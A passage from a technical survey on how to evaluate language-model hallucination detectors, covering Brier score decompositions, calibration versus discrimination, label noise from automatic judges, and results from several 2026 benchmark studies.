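The last term is pure noise. Weighted by group size and summed, it makes the miscalibration term too high by $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k c_k(1-c_k)$. The discrimination term is too high by the same amount minus $\bar c(1-\bar c)/N$, where $\bar c$ is the long-run base rate, because the observed base rate shifts along with the group rates. The uncertainty term is too low by $\bar c(1-\bar c)/N$. These errors cancel in the total, so the Brier score is unbiased even though its three terms are biased.

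Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, report the same pattern and note that the estimate of discrimination can be biased in either direction. By the formula above, it is biased downwards only when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Few detectors separate answers that well, so the bias usually makes their discrimination look better than it is.

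Suppose a detector randomly assigns each answer one of ten different scores between 0.19 and 0.21, and is tested on 100 answers, ten at each score, every one with a 20% risk of being wrong. Its true miscalibration and discrimination are both practically zero, but their expected estimates are 0.016 and 0.014, and the second is 9% of the uncertainty term. Its ECE would average about 0.10, even though the detector is almost perfectly calibrated.

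Ferro and Fricker's remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. With

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k), \qquad u = \frac{\bar o(1-\bar o)}{N-1}$$

the corrected miscalibration is the old one minus $v$, the corrected discrimination is the old one minus $v$ plus $u$, and the corrected uncertainty is the old one plus $u$. For the thousand-answer detector of the previous section, with its three large groups, this hardly matters: miscalibration goes from 0.0505 to 0.0501 and discrimination from 0.0525 to 0.0523. With ten answers per group it matters a lot.

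The correction is undefined for a group with one answer, and it can make a term negative. Ferro and Fricker also show that no version of the split is completely unbiased. Siegert (2013), who derived formulas for the sampling variance of the terms, found that the corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample than the uncorrected ones. With very small groups, the correction therefore reduces bias but adds variance, and a developer would do better to grade more answers.

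### Bins

Wider bins reduce the noise because each holds more answers, but they throw away whatever the detector knew about differences inside a bin. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. If $\bar s_k$ is the average score in bin $k$, two more terms are needed:

$$BS = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(s_i-\bar s_k)^2 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(s_i-\bar s_k)(o_i-\bar o_k)$$

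The first extra term measures the spread of scores within each bin, and the second measures how strongly higher scores within a bin go with wrong answers.

The five answers from the previous section, scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with errors at 0.4 and 0.8, show how much this can matter. Their Brier score is 0.162 under any grouping.

| Grouping | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
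| Every score its own group | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| Isotonic fit (CORP) | 0.062 | 0.140 |
| Two bins, split at 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.007 |

With two bins, the three main terms add up to 0.255, and the extra terms make up the difference of −0.093. An example with five answers exaggerates the problem, but a miscalibration term published without its bins is hard to interpret at any sample size. CORP removes the need to choose bins, but its estimates are still noisy because it fits its curve to the same outcomes that it then uses for grading.

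### Recalibration graded on its own data

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that this circularity makes a recalibrated Brier score too low. Suppose we replace the ten scores of the worthless detector above with the ten observed error rates. On the same 100 answers, the expected Brier score is 0.16 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.144, which looks like a useful improvement on the 0.16 that the true base rate would earn. On new answers, the noise in those ten rates adds error and the expected score is 0.16 × (1 + 1/10) = 0.176, so recalibration has made a harmless detector worse than quoting the base rate.

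Fitting the calibration map on one set of graded answers and scoring it on another avoids this problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* for a kind of source signal, a classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They trained one version with the passages paired with unanswerable questions and another without them. They then calibrated both versions on the same held-out examples and tested them on 1,312 questions from 164 new articles. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the passages lowered the Brier score from 0.106 to 0.088 and raised AUROC from 0.923 to 0.947. In a CORP decomposition, the discrimination term rose from 0.152 to 0.167, while miscalibration differed by only 0.002. They fitted the CORP curve on the test labels, but used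 it only to describe where the gap came from, not to correct the scores.

Held-out fitting gives a fair estimate of what a recalibrated detector will achieve, provided that future answers resemble the held-out ones, but it does not show how much the estimate would vary across test sets. To estimate that variation, researchers use the bootstrap. They resample the test set many times with replacement, recompute the figure each time, and report the range that covers, for example, the middle 95% of results. To compare two detectors, they compute the difference within each resample, so that an unusually hard batch of questions affects both.

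The bootstrap must resample related answers as a group. Zhang and colleagues resampled whole articles because questions about one article tend to be hard or easy together, and resampling single questions would have made the intervals too narrow. Their intervals still hold the trained classifiers and calibration maps fixed, so they leave out the variation that refitting would add. The bootstrap also doesn't correct bias. A miscalibration term built from squares can't be negative, so for a perfectly calibrated detector the interval will usually lie entirely above the true value of zero.

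### A radio forecast with good ranking and bad probabilities

*Tropospheric Ducting Prediction based on GFS Model Data at Inyarrimanha Ilgari Bundara* (Indermuehle and Suzuki, 2026) measures how much the quality of a model's ranking can differ from the quality of its probabilities. Their observatory, in a remote part of Western Australia, normally receives no signals from distant phone and television transmitters. But some layers of air trap radio waves and carry them for hundreds of kilometres. Indermuehle and Suzuki used weather-model data to predict, hour by hour, when this would spoil observations on each of 25 channels, and checked the predictions against 44,255 hours of monitoring.

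They graded the probabilities with the Brier skill score, which relates a Brier score to that of a forecast that always states the base rate:

$$BSS = 1-\frac{BS}{BS_{\text{base}}} = \frac{\text{discrimination}-\text{miscalibration}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A Brier skill of 0 is no better than predicting the base rate, and 1 is perfect. The channel at 2680 MHz had the highest AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of all 25, at 0.779, but its Brier skill was −0.470 on held-out data. On the data used for fitting, its skill was −0.196, and recalibrating on those same data raised it only to +0.010. The skill that remains after recalibration removes the miscalibration is discrimination as a share of uncertainty. Here that share is about 1%, which is optimistic because the channel was recalibrated and scored on the same data.

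Much of this follows from how rare the interference was. It affected 409 hours, or 0.9% of the total, so the uncertainty term is only 0.0092. Stated probabilities that miss the observed rates by about four percentage points are enough for a Brier skill of −0.196. Discrimination is small for the same reason. A simple alarm that went off in 76% of the hours with interference and 20% of the hours without would have an AUC of about 0.78. With interference in 0.9% of hours, the chance of interference would be 3.4% when the alarm sounded and 0.3% when it didn't, and the best possible Brier skill would be 0.017. If half of all hours had interference, the same alarm's best possible skill would be 0.31.

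So the alarm does rank hours by risk, and interference is twelve times as likely in an hour with it on as in one with it off. But interference is unlikely in any hour, even with the alarm on, and a constant forecast of 0.9% is seldom far wrong. Indermuehle and Suzuki conclude that the channel carries almost no usable probabilistic information, and publish it without fitted weights. Their conclusion seems right for anyone who needs a probability, though it seems to undervalue the ranking slightly.

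Rarity can't be the whole explanation. The neighbouring channel at 2650 MHz had interference in 2.9% of hours and a slightly lower AUC, 0.757, yet its skill was +0.194. AUC averages over all pairs of hours with and without interference, so it doesn't show whether the riskiest hours are much riskier than the rest, which discrimination depends on when events are rare. The AUC also measures the physical prediction, while the skill measures a probability that a fitted model derived from that prediction and other inputs. The same mismatch occurs when a developer reports AUROC for a raw signal and a Brier score for a calibrated product.

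### Test sets with different base rates

As the previous section explained, Brier scores and discrimination terms cannot be compared between test sets with different base rates, even when expressed as shares of uncertainty. By Hoessly's arithmetic, when the true risk rises from 10% to 20%, the expected Brier score of a perfect prediction rises by 0.07, seven times the increase caused by a prediction error of ten percentage points.

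Miscalibration also does not carry over to data with a different error rate. In the thousand-answer example, 65% of the answers scored 0.9 are wrong. If there were ten times as many right answers, scored in the same proportions, only 16% of the answers scored 0.9 would be wrong. A recalibration map fitted on the original set would then overstate their risk of error fourfold.

Detectors tested on the same answers with the same labels can be compared on Brier score, calibration, discrimination and AUROC. Across test sets, AUROC is the safest to compare because the base rate does not affect it directly. Discrimination can also be compared across test sets if the analyst first reweights right and wrong answers so that each set has the same base rate. The thousand-answer detector's discrimination is 33% of uncertainty at its original base rate of 20% wrong answers, and 38% when the answers are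 reweighted so that half are wrong. Reweighting assumes that right answers and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores when the base rate changes. Harder questions may well break that assumption by making the wrong answers look different.

Pooling test sets with different error rates lets a detector score well just by telling the sets apart. In data from *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), three small models wrongly answered 72.3% of the questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and 30.3% of those from TriviaQA, a trivia set. If the two sets are mixed in equal parts, a detector that only recognises which set each question came from has an AUROC of 0.71, which is within the range that published detectors reach. Indermuehle and Suzuki had the same problem with seasons. On 12 of their 25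 channels, the month and hour alone gave a better pooled AUC than their physical prediction, so they compared hours only within the same month and three-hour block. The equivalent for detectors is to compute AUROC within each dataset and then average the results.

### Wrong labels

So far we have treated the outcomes $o_i$ as known. In most benchmarks, a program assigns them by comparing each answer with a short reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues examined what such programs measure.

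An answer can be judged a hallucination by two different criteria. Under reference faithfulness, it is a hallucination if the reference fails to support any of its claims. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail, such as a name or date, is false. The criteria agree when the answer is wrong, when it is correct with nothing added, and when it is correct but adds a false detail. They disagree when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. For example, when asked which city the River Yarra flows through, one model answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria. The reference contained only "Melbourne", so a judge model applying the faithfulness criterion labelled the answer a hallucination.

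To measure how often this happens, Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers by hand for factual correctness and had GPT-5-mini label the same answers for factual correctness and for faithfulness. GPT-5-mini's factual and faithfulness labels differed on 29.6% of answers with short prompts and 34.2% with structured ones. Changing the prompt's structure while keeping the factual criterion changed only 4.3% of the labels. With the short faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 266 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted and missed 13 of the 401 hallucinations. With the short factual prompt, it wrongly flagged 60 and missed 67.

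A second experiment tested whether the extra details caused the judge's false alarms. The researchers shortened 138 answers that two annotators had both accepted to just the part that answered the question. Under the faithfulness prompt, the judge's false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the extra details explain more than half of the false alarms but not all.

A stronger judge does not necessarily reduce the risk of mislabeling. Under the same faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28. Faithfulness labels are right for a system that must stick to its documents, and become errors only when the benchmark is meant to measure truth.

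The study did not rescore any detectors, so it gives no direct measure of how their results would change. The arithmetic gives an idea. Suppose that the labeller flags a share $\alpha$ of right answers and misses a share $\beta$ of wrong ones, whatever score the detector gave them. A group with the true error rate $c_k$ then appears to have the rate

$$c_k' = \alpha + \lambda c_k, \qquad \lambda = 1-\alpha-\beta$$

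All differences between groups shrink by the factor $\lambda$, so discrimination shrinks by $\lambda^2$. Uncertainty becomes that of the apparent base rate $\bar o' = \alpha+\lambda\bar o$. Miscalibration becomes the squared distance from the scores to the apparent rates, which may be larger or smaller than the true one. AUROC moves towards 0.5:

$$\text{AUROC}' - 0.5 = (\text{AUROC}-0.5)\,\frac{\lambda\,\bar o(1-\bar o)}{\bar o'(1-\bar o')}$$

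The table applies GPT-5-mini's error rates with the two short prompts to the thousand-answer detector.

| Labels | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.83 |
| Judge, factual prompt | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.194 | 0.211 | 0.69 |
| Judge, faithfulness prompt | 0.108 | 0.010 | 0.236 | 0.333 | 0.60 |

With faithfulness labels, a good detector loses four fifths of its measured discrimination and looks close to useless. Even the better labels halve its measured discrimination. They also make the detector look better calibrated than it is, because it overstates the risk and false alarms in the labels raise the apparent error rate to match. Recalibrating on such labels would train the detector to predict the labeller's judgments rather than actual errors.

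Human labels have the same problem on a smaller scale. The two annotators disagreed on 29 of the 300 answers that both labelled. If they err independently and equally often in both directions, each is wrong about 5% of the time. That would still reduce the measured discrimination by a fifth.

Random label errors affect all detectors in the same direction, but errors that correlate with a detector's score can make it appear to discriminate when it doesn't. In Valjakka and colleagues' data, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, even under the factual prompt. Some confidence signals, such as the probability of the whole sequence, also depend on length. Suppose that 20% of both short and long answers are wrong, and that a labeller catches all of these but also flags 10% of the short right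 answers and 70% of the long ones. A detector that measures only length would then have an AUROC of 0.74 on the labels and 0.5 on the truth. A detector that ignored length and looked for actual errors would score lower on these labels than on the truth, so the ranking of detectors could be reversed.

Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any automatic labeller against a small set of human labels that apply the intended criterion. A developer can also use this set to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and then recover the true rates as $(c_k'-\alpha)/\lambda$. This correction adds noise. For the faithfulness labels, it multiplies the discrimination term, and any sampling error in that term, by about five. The correction also fails if the labeller's mistakes depend on the score.

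## Benchmarks that report calibration and discrimination side by side

Most benchmarks grade detectors only on how well they rank answers. Li and colleagues, for example, use AUROC as their primary metric for all 16 detectors, so their results don't show which detector is best calibrated.

Calibration error alone can be just as misleading, especially where errors are rare. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) points out that when most items are clean, a detector that scores everything zero has a very small ECE. If 5% of items are wrong, its ECE is 0.05, even though it has found no errors. Computing ECE only over flagged items avoids this problem but ignores missed errors, so the study also reports a Brier score over the whole corpus.

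A few recent studies measure both properties on the same answers.

### Claims in long answers

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares consistency signals for individual claims. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions on science and geography. The researchers sampled ten more answers to every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split the original answers into claims and graded each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article.

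The simplest scorer, claim-response entailment, averages the probability that each sampled answer supports the claim. Graph-based scorers link each claim to the sampled answers that support it and measure how central the claim is in that network. Closeness centrality measures how close a claim is to every other node, and PageRank measures how often a random walk along the links would visit it. Other scorers turn the claim into a question, ask the model that question several times and compare the replies. The table gives results for biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

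| Scorer | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness centrality | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Claim-response entailment | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| PageRank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Semantic entropy of replies to a question | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Exact match of replies to a question | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

PageRank ranks claims almost as well as entailment does, but its ECE is six times as large because its values are far too low to be read as probabilities that claims are true. They add up to 1 over the whole network, and a typical network here held about 75 distinct claims plus the sampled answers, so the average value is close to 0.01. Since 72% of the claims were true, the ECE of 0.71 is almost exactly the gap between 0.72 and 0.01. For GPT-4o, with 79% of claims true, the ECE was 0.78. A developer could remove most of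 this error by recalibrating on some graded claims.

The opposite happened when the researchers scored whole sentences. Exact match of replies had the lowest ECE in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, its ECE was 0.10 but its Brier score was 0.25. Because 46% of those sentences counted as correct, a detector that gave every sentence a 46% chance of being correct would also have had a Brier score of 0.25.

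These results depend on automatic grades. GPT-4o regraded a sample and agreed with Gemini on 89–92% of claims, but on only 82–85% of sentences, which can mix true and false claims. The scorers' best AUROC for each model was also lower on science and geography (0.67 to 0.72) than on biographies (0.73 to 0.80).

### Good calibration without discrimination

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Natural Questions (Google searches), and ARC-Challenge (school science).

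The paper's abstract ranks an entailment check first, with an AUROC of 0.88, but that figure apparently comes from an earlier run with 24 questions and larger models. In the paper's 600-answer run, the same check reached only 0.584. All the figures below are from the 600-answer run.

Semantic entropy had the best ECE, 0.083, but its AUROC was 0.527, which with 600 answers is only about one standard error above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Self-evaluation had the best AUROC, 0.688, with an ECE of 0.390. Cherif suggests that its lower ECE may make semantic entropy more useful where a system weighs risks. This seems backwards, for the same reason that preferring perplexity to P(True) would be a mistake in Fadeeva and colleagues' data.

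The figure of 0.083 also has problems. On these small models, semantic entropy tended to be slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. After seeing the labels, Cherif reversed the scores of this detector and two others by subtracting them from 1. Cherif claims that this does not affect calibration, but it turns a stated risk of 20% into one of 80%. The low ECE therefore belongs to a score in which disagreement among samples counts as evidence that an answer is right, the opposite of the assumption behind semantic entropy.

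Pooling the three question sets hides a larger calibration problem within individual sets. The models got 93% of TruthfulQA answers wrong, but only 2.5% of ARC-Challenge answers. A detector that only recognised which of these two sets a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.95 on them. Semantic entropy's pooled AUROC is close to 0.5, so its average score probably differs little between the two sets. If the averages were equal, they would differ from the actual error rate by at least 45 percentage points on at least one set. The pooled calibration would then not help someone who asks only one kind of question.

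Self-evaluation had AUROCs of 0.71 on TruthfulQA, 0.72 on ARC-Challenge and 0.56 on Natural Questions, so its pooled result does not come only from distinguishing the datasets. But the ARC-Challenge figure is based on only five wrong answers. The paper also defines self-evaluation as the model's rating of its own claims but later credits its success to similarity between repeated samples, so it is unclear which signal produced the 0.688.

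### Decision models as judges

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a much larger scale. A decision model chooses between fixed verdicts and returns a probability for each, without writing text. The study covers five decision models: jev, d1, clef, pplx and gpt-6-luna. For comparison, the researchers asked gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, for a verdict and its own estimate of the probabilities.

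All six judged 9,852 items from six existing datasets. The researchers sorted these into five types of "hallucination", a term they use for more than factual errors. Factual contradiction is a false claim, and factual fabrication is an invented, unverifiable or exaggerated one. Context inconsistency is a claim that conflicts with a supplied document or goes beyond it. The other two are self-contradiction and failure to follow instructions. Each type has its own yes-or-no task, so an answer without the target error may still contain another.

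AUROC, as used so far, measures how well a judge's probability $p$ that an item contains the error ranks items with the error above items without it. A separate question is how well $p$ shows which of the judge's own verdicts to trust. To measure this, Liu and colleagues turn $p$ into a verdict at a cut-off of 0.5 and define confidence as $c=\max(p,\,1-p)$. Their conf-AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

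A judge can rank every hallucinated answer above every sound one and still tend to be more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its correct ones. Suppose three sound answers get hallucination probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and one hallucinated answer gets 0.9. The hallucinated answer ranks highest, so the ordinary AUROC is 1. But the answer at 0.8 is a false alarm with a confidence of 0.8, while two of the three correct verdicts have a confidence of only 0.6, so Conf-AUROC is 1/3, which is worse than guessing.

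Liu and colleagues report conf-AUROC for the second job. For the first, they define an ordinary AUROC but report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated items and the share of sound items that a judge classifies correctly. On context inconsistency, gpt-6-luna had a balanced accuracy of 64% because it flagged 70% of the sound answers, though it missed only 2% of the hallucinated ones. Balanced accuracy depends on both the ranking and the cut-off, so this score doesn't show whether the model ranked the answers poorly or needed a higher cut-off.

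A single score can also hide differences between judges. On the same task, pplx and gpt-6-sol both scored about 83%, but pplx missed 31.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 3.2% of sound answers, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%.

### How far to trust a confident verdict

Four of the decision models were mildly overconfident, with ECEs from 0.083 to 0.136. gpt-6-sol had an ECE of 0.157 and gpt-6-luna had 0.187. ECE here compares a judge's confidence in its verdicts with the share of verdicts that are correct, rather than its stated risk of hallucination with the share of answers that are hallucinated. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers a risk of 0.9 and another 100 a risk of 0.1, and 80 of the first group and none of the second are hallucinated. The judge overstates the risk by ten percentage points in both groups. But it is 90% confident in every verdict,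 and 180 of the 200 verdicts are correct, so its ECE is zero.

The calibration slope, another measure of overconfidence, is how much the log-odds of an error rise when the judge's stated log-odds rise by one. A slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme. The median slope for gpt-6-sol was 0.36. With no other bias, errors would occur in about 84% of the cases where the judge states a probability of 99%.

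Confidence separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones only moderately. The decision models' conf-AUROC, averaged over the five error types, ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. Even when gpt-6-luna gave a confidence of 0.9 or more, only 77% of its verdicts were correct.

The most striking contrast is between gpt-6-sol, which made 69% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and clef, which made 10% of its errors there. But gpt-6-sol gave 88% of its verdicts that much confidence and clef only 25%, so for both judges a verdict below 0.9 was about three times as likely to be wrong as one at or above it. The contrast therefore mostly reflects the scale of each judge's confidence, and is little evidence of how well that confidence picks out mistakes. The scales also differ in how they are produced, since gpt-6-sol states its own estimates while decision models such as clef return label probabilities.

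The next table averages the five decision models for each type of error. The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy.

| Error type | Items | Share with the error | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Conf-AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 1,621 | 21% | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.70 |
| Factual fabrication | 1,616 | 21% | 0.08 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| Context inconsistency | 2,675 | 35% | 0.07 | 0.093 | 0.74 |
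| Self-contradiction | 1,646 | 33% | 0.13 | 0.136 | 0.70 |
| Instructions not followed | 2,294 | 70% | 0.14 | 0.145 | 0.64 |

Calibration and discrimination are partly correlated, as judges did worst on both with instructions. But factual fabrication has the best conf-AUROC of all, even though its ECE is almost the same as self-contradiction's. Factual contradiction has the same conf-AUROC as self-contradiction but a much lower ECE.

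Across the decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variance in overconfidence and the choice of model only 15%, so a developer who recalibrates a judge on one kind of material should expect to do it again for another. It is harder to tell which differences between the datasets matter, because context inconsistency and instruction following each come from a single dataset, and the datasets also differ in error rate, answer length and who wrote the answers. In HADTest, where GPT-4o had inserted the errors, every judge scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications than on contradictions. In FAVABench, which has errors that models made on their own, the judges showed no consistent difference.

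### Passing doubtful cases to another judge

Moderately informative confidence can still be useful when several judges are available. Liu and colleagues built cascades from the three best decision models for each error type. The strongest model judges every item and passes those it is least confident about to the second model, which can pass its own least confident cases to the third. For factual contradiction, the best cascade passed 30% of items from pplx to gpt-6-luna, and 9% of those on to jev.

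Each model passes a fixed share of its items to the next judge, so the cascade uses only the order of the confidences. Recalibrating a model without changing that order would not change the results. The cascade therefore tests how well confidence separates good verdicts from bad ones, and whether the next judge does better on the doubtful cases.

The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. For the "best setting", the researchers used the same items to choose the shares to pass on and to score the results. For the "cross-fitted" column, they chose the shares on four fifths of the items and scored the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had scored every fifth.

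| Error type | Best single decision model | Cascade, best setting | Cascade, cross-fitted | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| Factual fabrication | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| Context inconsistency | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 82.7 |
| Self-contradiction | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Instructions not followed | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 78.9 |

On the first three types, the cross-fitted cascades beat the best single decision model by 1.6 to 2.8 points, and the 95% intervals exclude zero. They appear to perform about as well as gpt-6-sol at 1.3% to 3.3% of the cost. At the best settings, the cascades' advantage over gpt-6-sol was statistically significant for fabrication and context inconsistency, but after cross-fitting all three intervals include zero. Even the cross-fitted figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose and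 ordered the models using the full sample.

For self-contradiction, the best cascade passed no cases to a second model. Decision models tended to make the same mistakes on this type, so a second opinion was of little use. When pplx was paired with each of the other decision models, 51% to 57% of the errors made by either model were made by both. Simple majority voting gained about one point on the two factual types but did worse than the best single model on the other three, because two weaker judges could outvote a stronger one.

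### Why ECE and AUROC do not add up

All these benchmarks show that good calibration and good discrimination do not always occur together in real detectors. They do not show how much each property contributes to a detector's value, because ECE and AUROC do not add up to a single total.

Two detectors can have the same ECE but very different miscalibration terms. If a detector's stated risks are off by ten percentage points for every answer, its ECE is 0.10 and its miscalibration term is 0.01. If they are completely wrong for a tenth of the answers and exact for the rest, its ECE is still 0.10, but its miscalibration term is 0.10.

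Two detectors can also have the same AUROC and ECE but differ in discrimination, as measured by the discrimination term of the Brier score. Take 200 answers, half of them wrong. One detector assigns an error probability of 0.75 to 100 answers, of which 75 are wrong, and 0.25 to the other 100, of which 25 are wrong. Another assigns 1 to 50 answers, all of them wrong, and 1/3 to the other 150, of which 50 are wrong. Both have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.75. But the discrimination term is 0.063 for the first detector and 0.083 for the second, and their Brier scores are 0.188 and 0.167. The second detector does better on both because it identifies half of the errors with certainty.

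Bouchard and colleagues report Brier scores alongside ECE and AUROC, but a Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. PageRank's Brier score of 0.70 must be mostly miscalibration, because always forecasting the base rate would score about 0.20. Recalibration would bring the score below 0.20 by an amount that depends on the discrimination term, which PageRank's AUROC of 0.77 does not determine.

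### A study that applies the split

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the Brier score with CORP. In the result described in the previous section, a classifier that predicts whether a passage contains the answer did better when it was trained with the passages for unanswerable questions instead of blanks in their place. That result was for Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They repeated the comparison with Gemma-2-9B, and with RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents.

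| Test set and model | Unanswerable passages in training | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Qwen | Kept | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| SQuAD, Qwen | Blank | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.152 | 0.250 |
| SQuAD, Gemma | Kept | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.250 |
| SQuAD, Gemma | Blank | 0.121 | 0.007 | 0.136 | 0.250 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen | Kept | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.147 | 0.162 |
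| RepLiQA, Qwen | Blank | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | Kept | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.140 | 0.162 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | Blank | 0.064 | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.162 |

Discrimination accounts for about three quarters to nine tenths of the gap in each pair. Both versions had already gone through the same calibration, so the better one leads mainly because it separates the questions better.

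The blank-passage classifiers also show that a test can easily overstate how well a detector discriminates. In cross-validation, their AUROCs were at least 0.998 when the unanswerable questions came with blank passages. With the real passages, their AUROCs fell to between 0.534 and 0.924, depending on the model and the layer that supplied the activations.

A large discrimination term doesn't prove that a classifier works as intended. On RepLiQA, discrimination reaches 91% of uncertainty for Qwen. But a classifier given only the question, without the passage, had an AUROC of 0.982. Another that used only the number of words in the question and passage had a Brier score of 0.041, slightly better than Gemma's 0.042. On the unanswerable questions alone, the word-count classifier scored 0.050, against 0.098 for Qwen's classifier and 0.138 for Gemma's. The overall Brier score hides the weakness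 of Qwen's and Gemma's classifiers on these questions because answerable questions outnumber unanswerable ones by about four to one. Similar shortcuts barely beat guessing on SQuAD, so its results are better evidence of whether a classifier works as intended.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a confidence signal based on how unlikely the model was to reply that the question is unanswerable. Combining it with the better classifier lowered the Brier score by at most 0.004 on SQuAD and raised it slightly on RepLiQA. Keeping the passages during training did not always help, since blank passages gave a slightly better combined score on SQuAD with a simpler classifier for Gemma and with activations from Qwen's last layer.

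These results concern whether a passage contains an answer, but a model can still answer wrongly from a passage that does. The researchers therefore used the classifiers to filter answers to 11,873 further SQuAD questions and scored the results with F1, which here gives credit for matching the reference answer and for declining unanswerable questions. For Qwen, the better classifier blocked 558 exactly correct answers, compared with 1,060 for the other, but let through about 100 more answers to unanswerable questions. Qwen's F1 was 82.7 with the better classifier, 78.7 with the other, and 81.5 with no filter. The 95% interval for the difference between the better classifier and no filter, adjusted for multiple comparisons, includes zero. Gemma's F1 rose more, from 70.7 without a filter to 78.9 with the better classifier.

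## Experiments that sort errors by consistency and confidence

A detector with a fairly high AUROC may find every kind of error moderately well, or it may find one kind easily and miss another altogether. To tell these cases apart, researchers divide the wrong answers into groups and measure how well the detector separates each group from the same set of right answers.

The overall AUROC is the average of the group AUROCs, weighted by group size. AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one, and the wrong one comes from group $g$ with probability $\pi_g$, the group's share of all errors. Therefore

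$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\text{AUROC}_g$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and semantic entropy takes only two values, zero if all samples agree and a positive number if they don't. It is zero for 630 of the right answers and 70 of the wrong ones. Each of those 70 errors ties with 630 right answers and scores below the other 170, so their AUROC is 0.39. Each of the other 130 errors scores above 630 right answers and ties with 170, so their AUROC is 0.89. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the errors (35% and 65%), which is 0.72. That is within the usual range of published results, even though the detector is worse than guessing on about a third of the errors.

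Murphy's discrimination term can't be broken down so simply, because it depends on the error rate at each score, and that rate counts together all the errors that share that score.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any differs. As in semantic entropy, two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The four models tested, all from 2024, were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters.

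For each model and dataset, the researchers built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones, then added the same number of right answers to each. The right answers may differ between the two sets, so the identity holds only approximately. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight model-dataset pairs.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
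|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes of this model and a second one | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong. The probes in the table were trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. When they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, their AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.69 to 0.79, and adding a second model raised it to 0.79–0.88.

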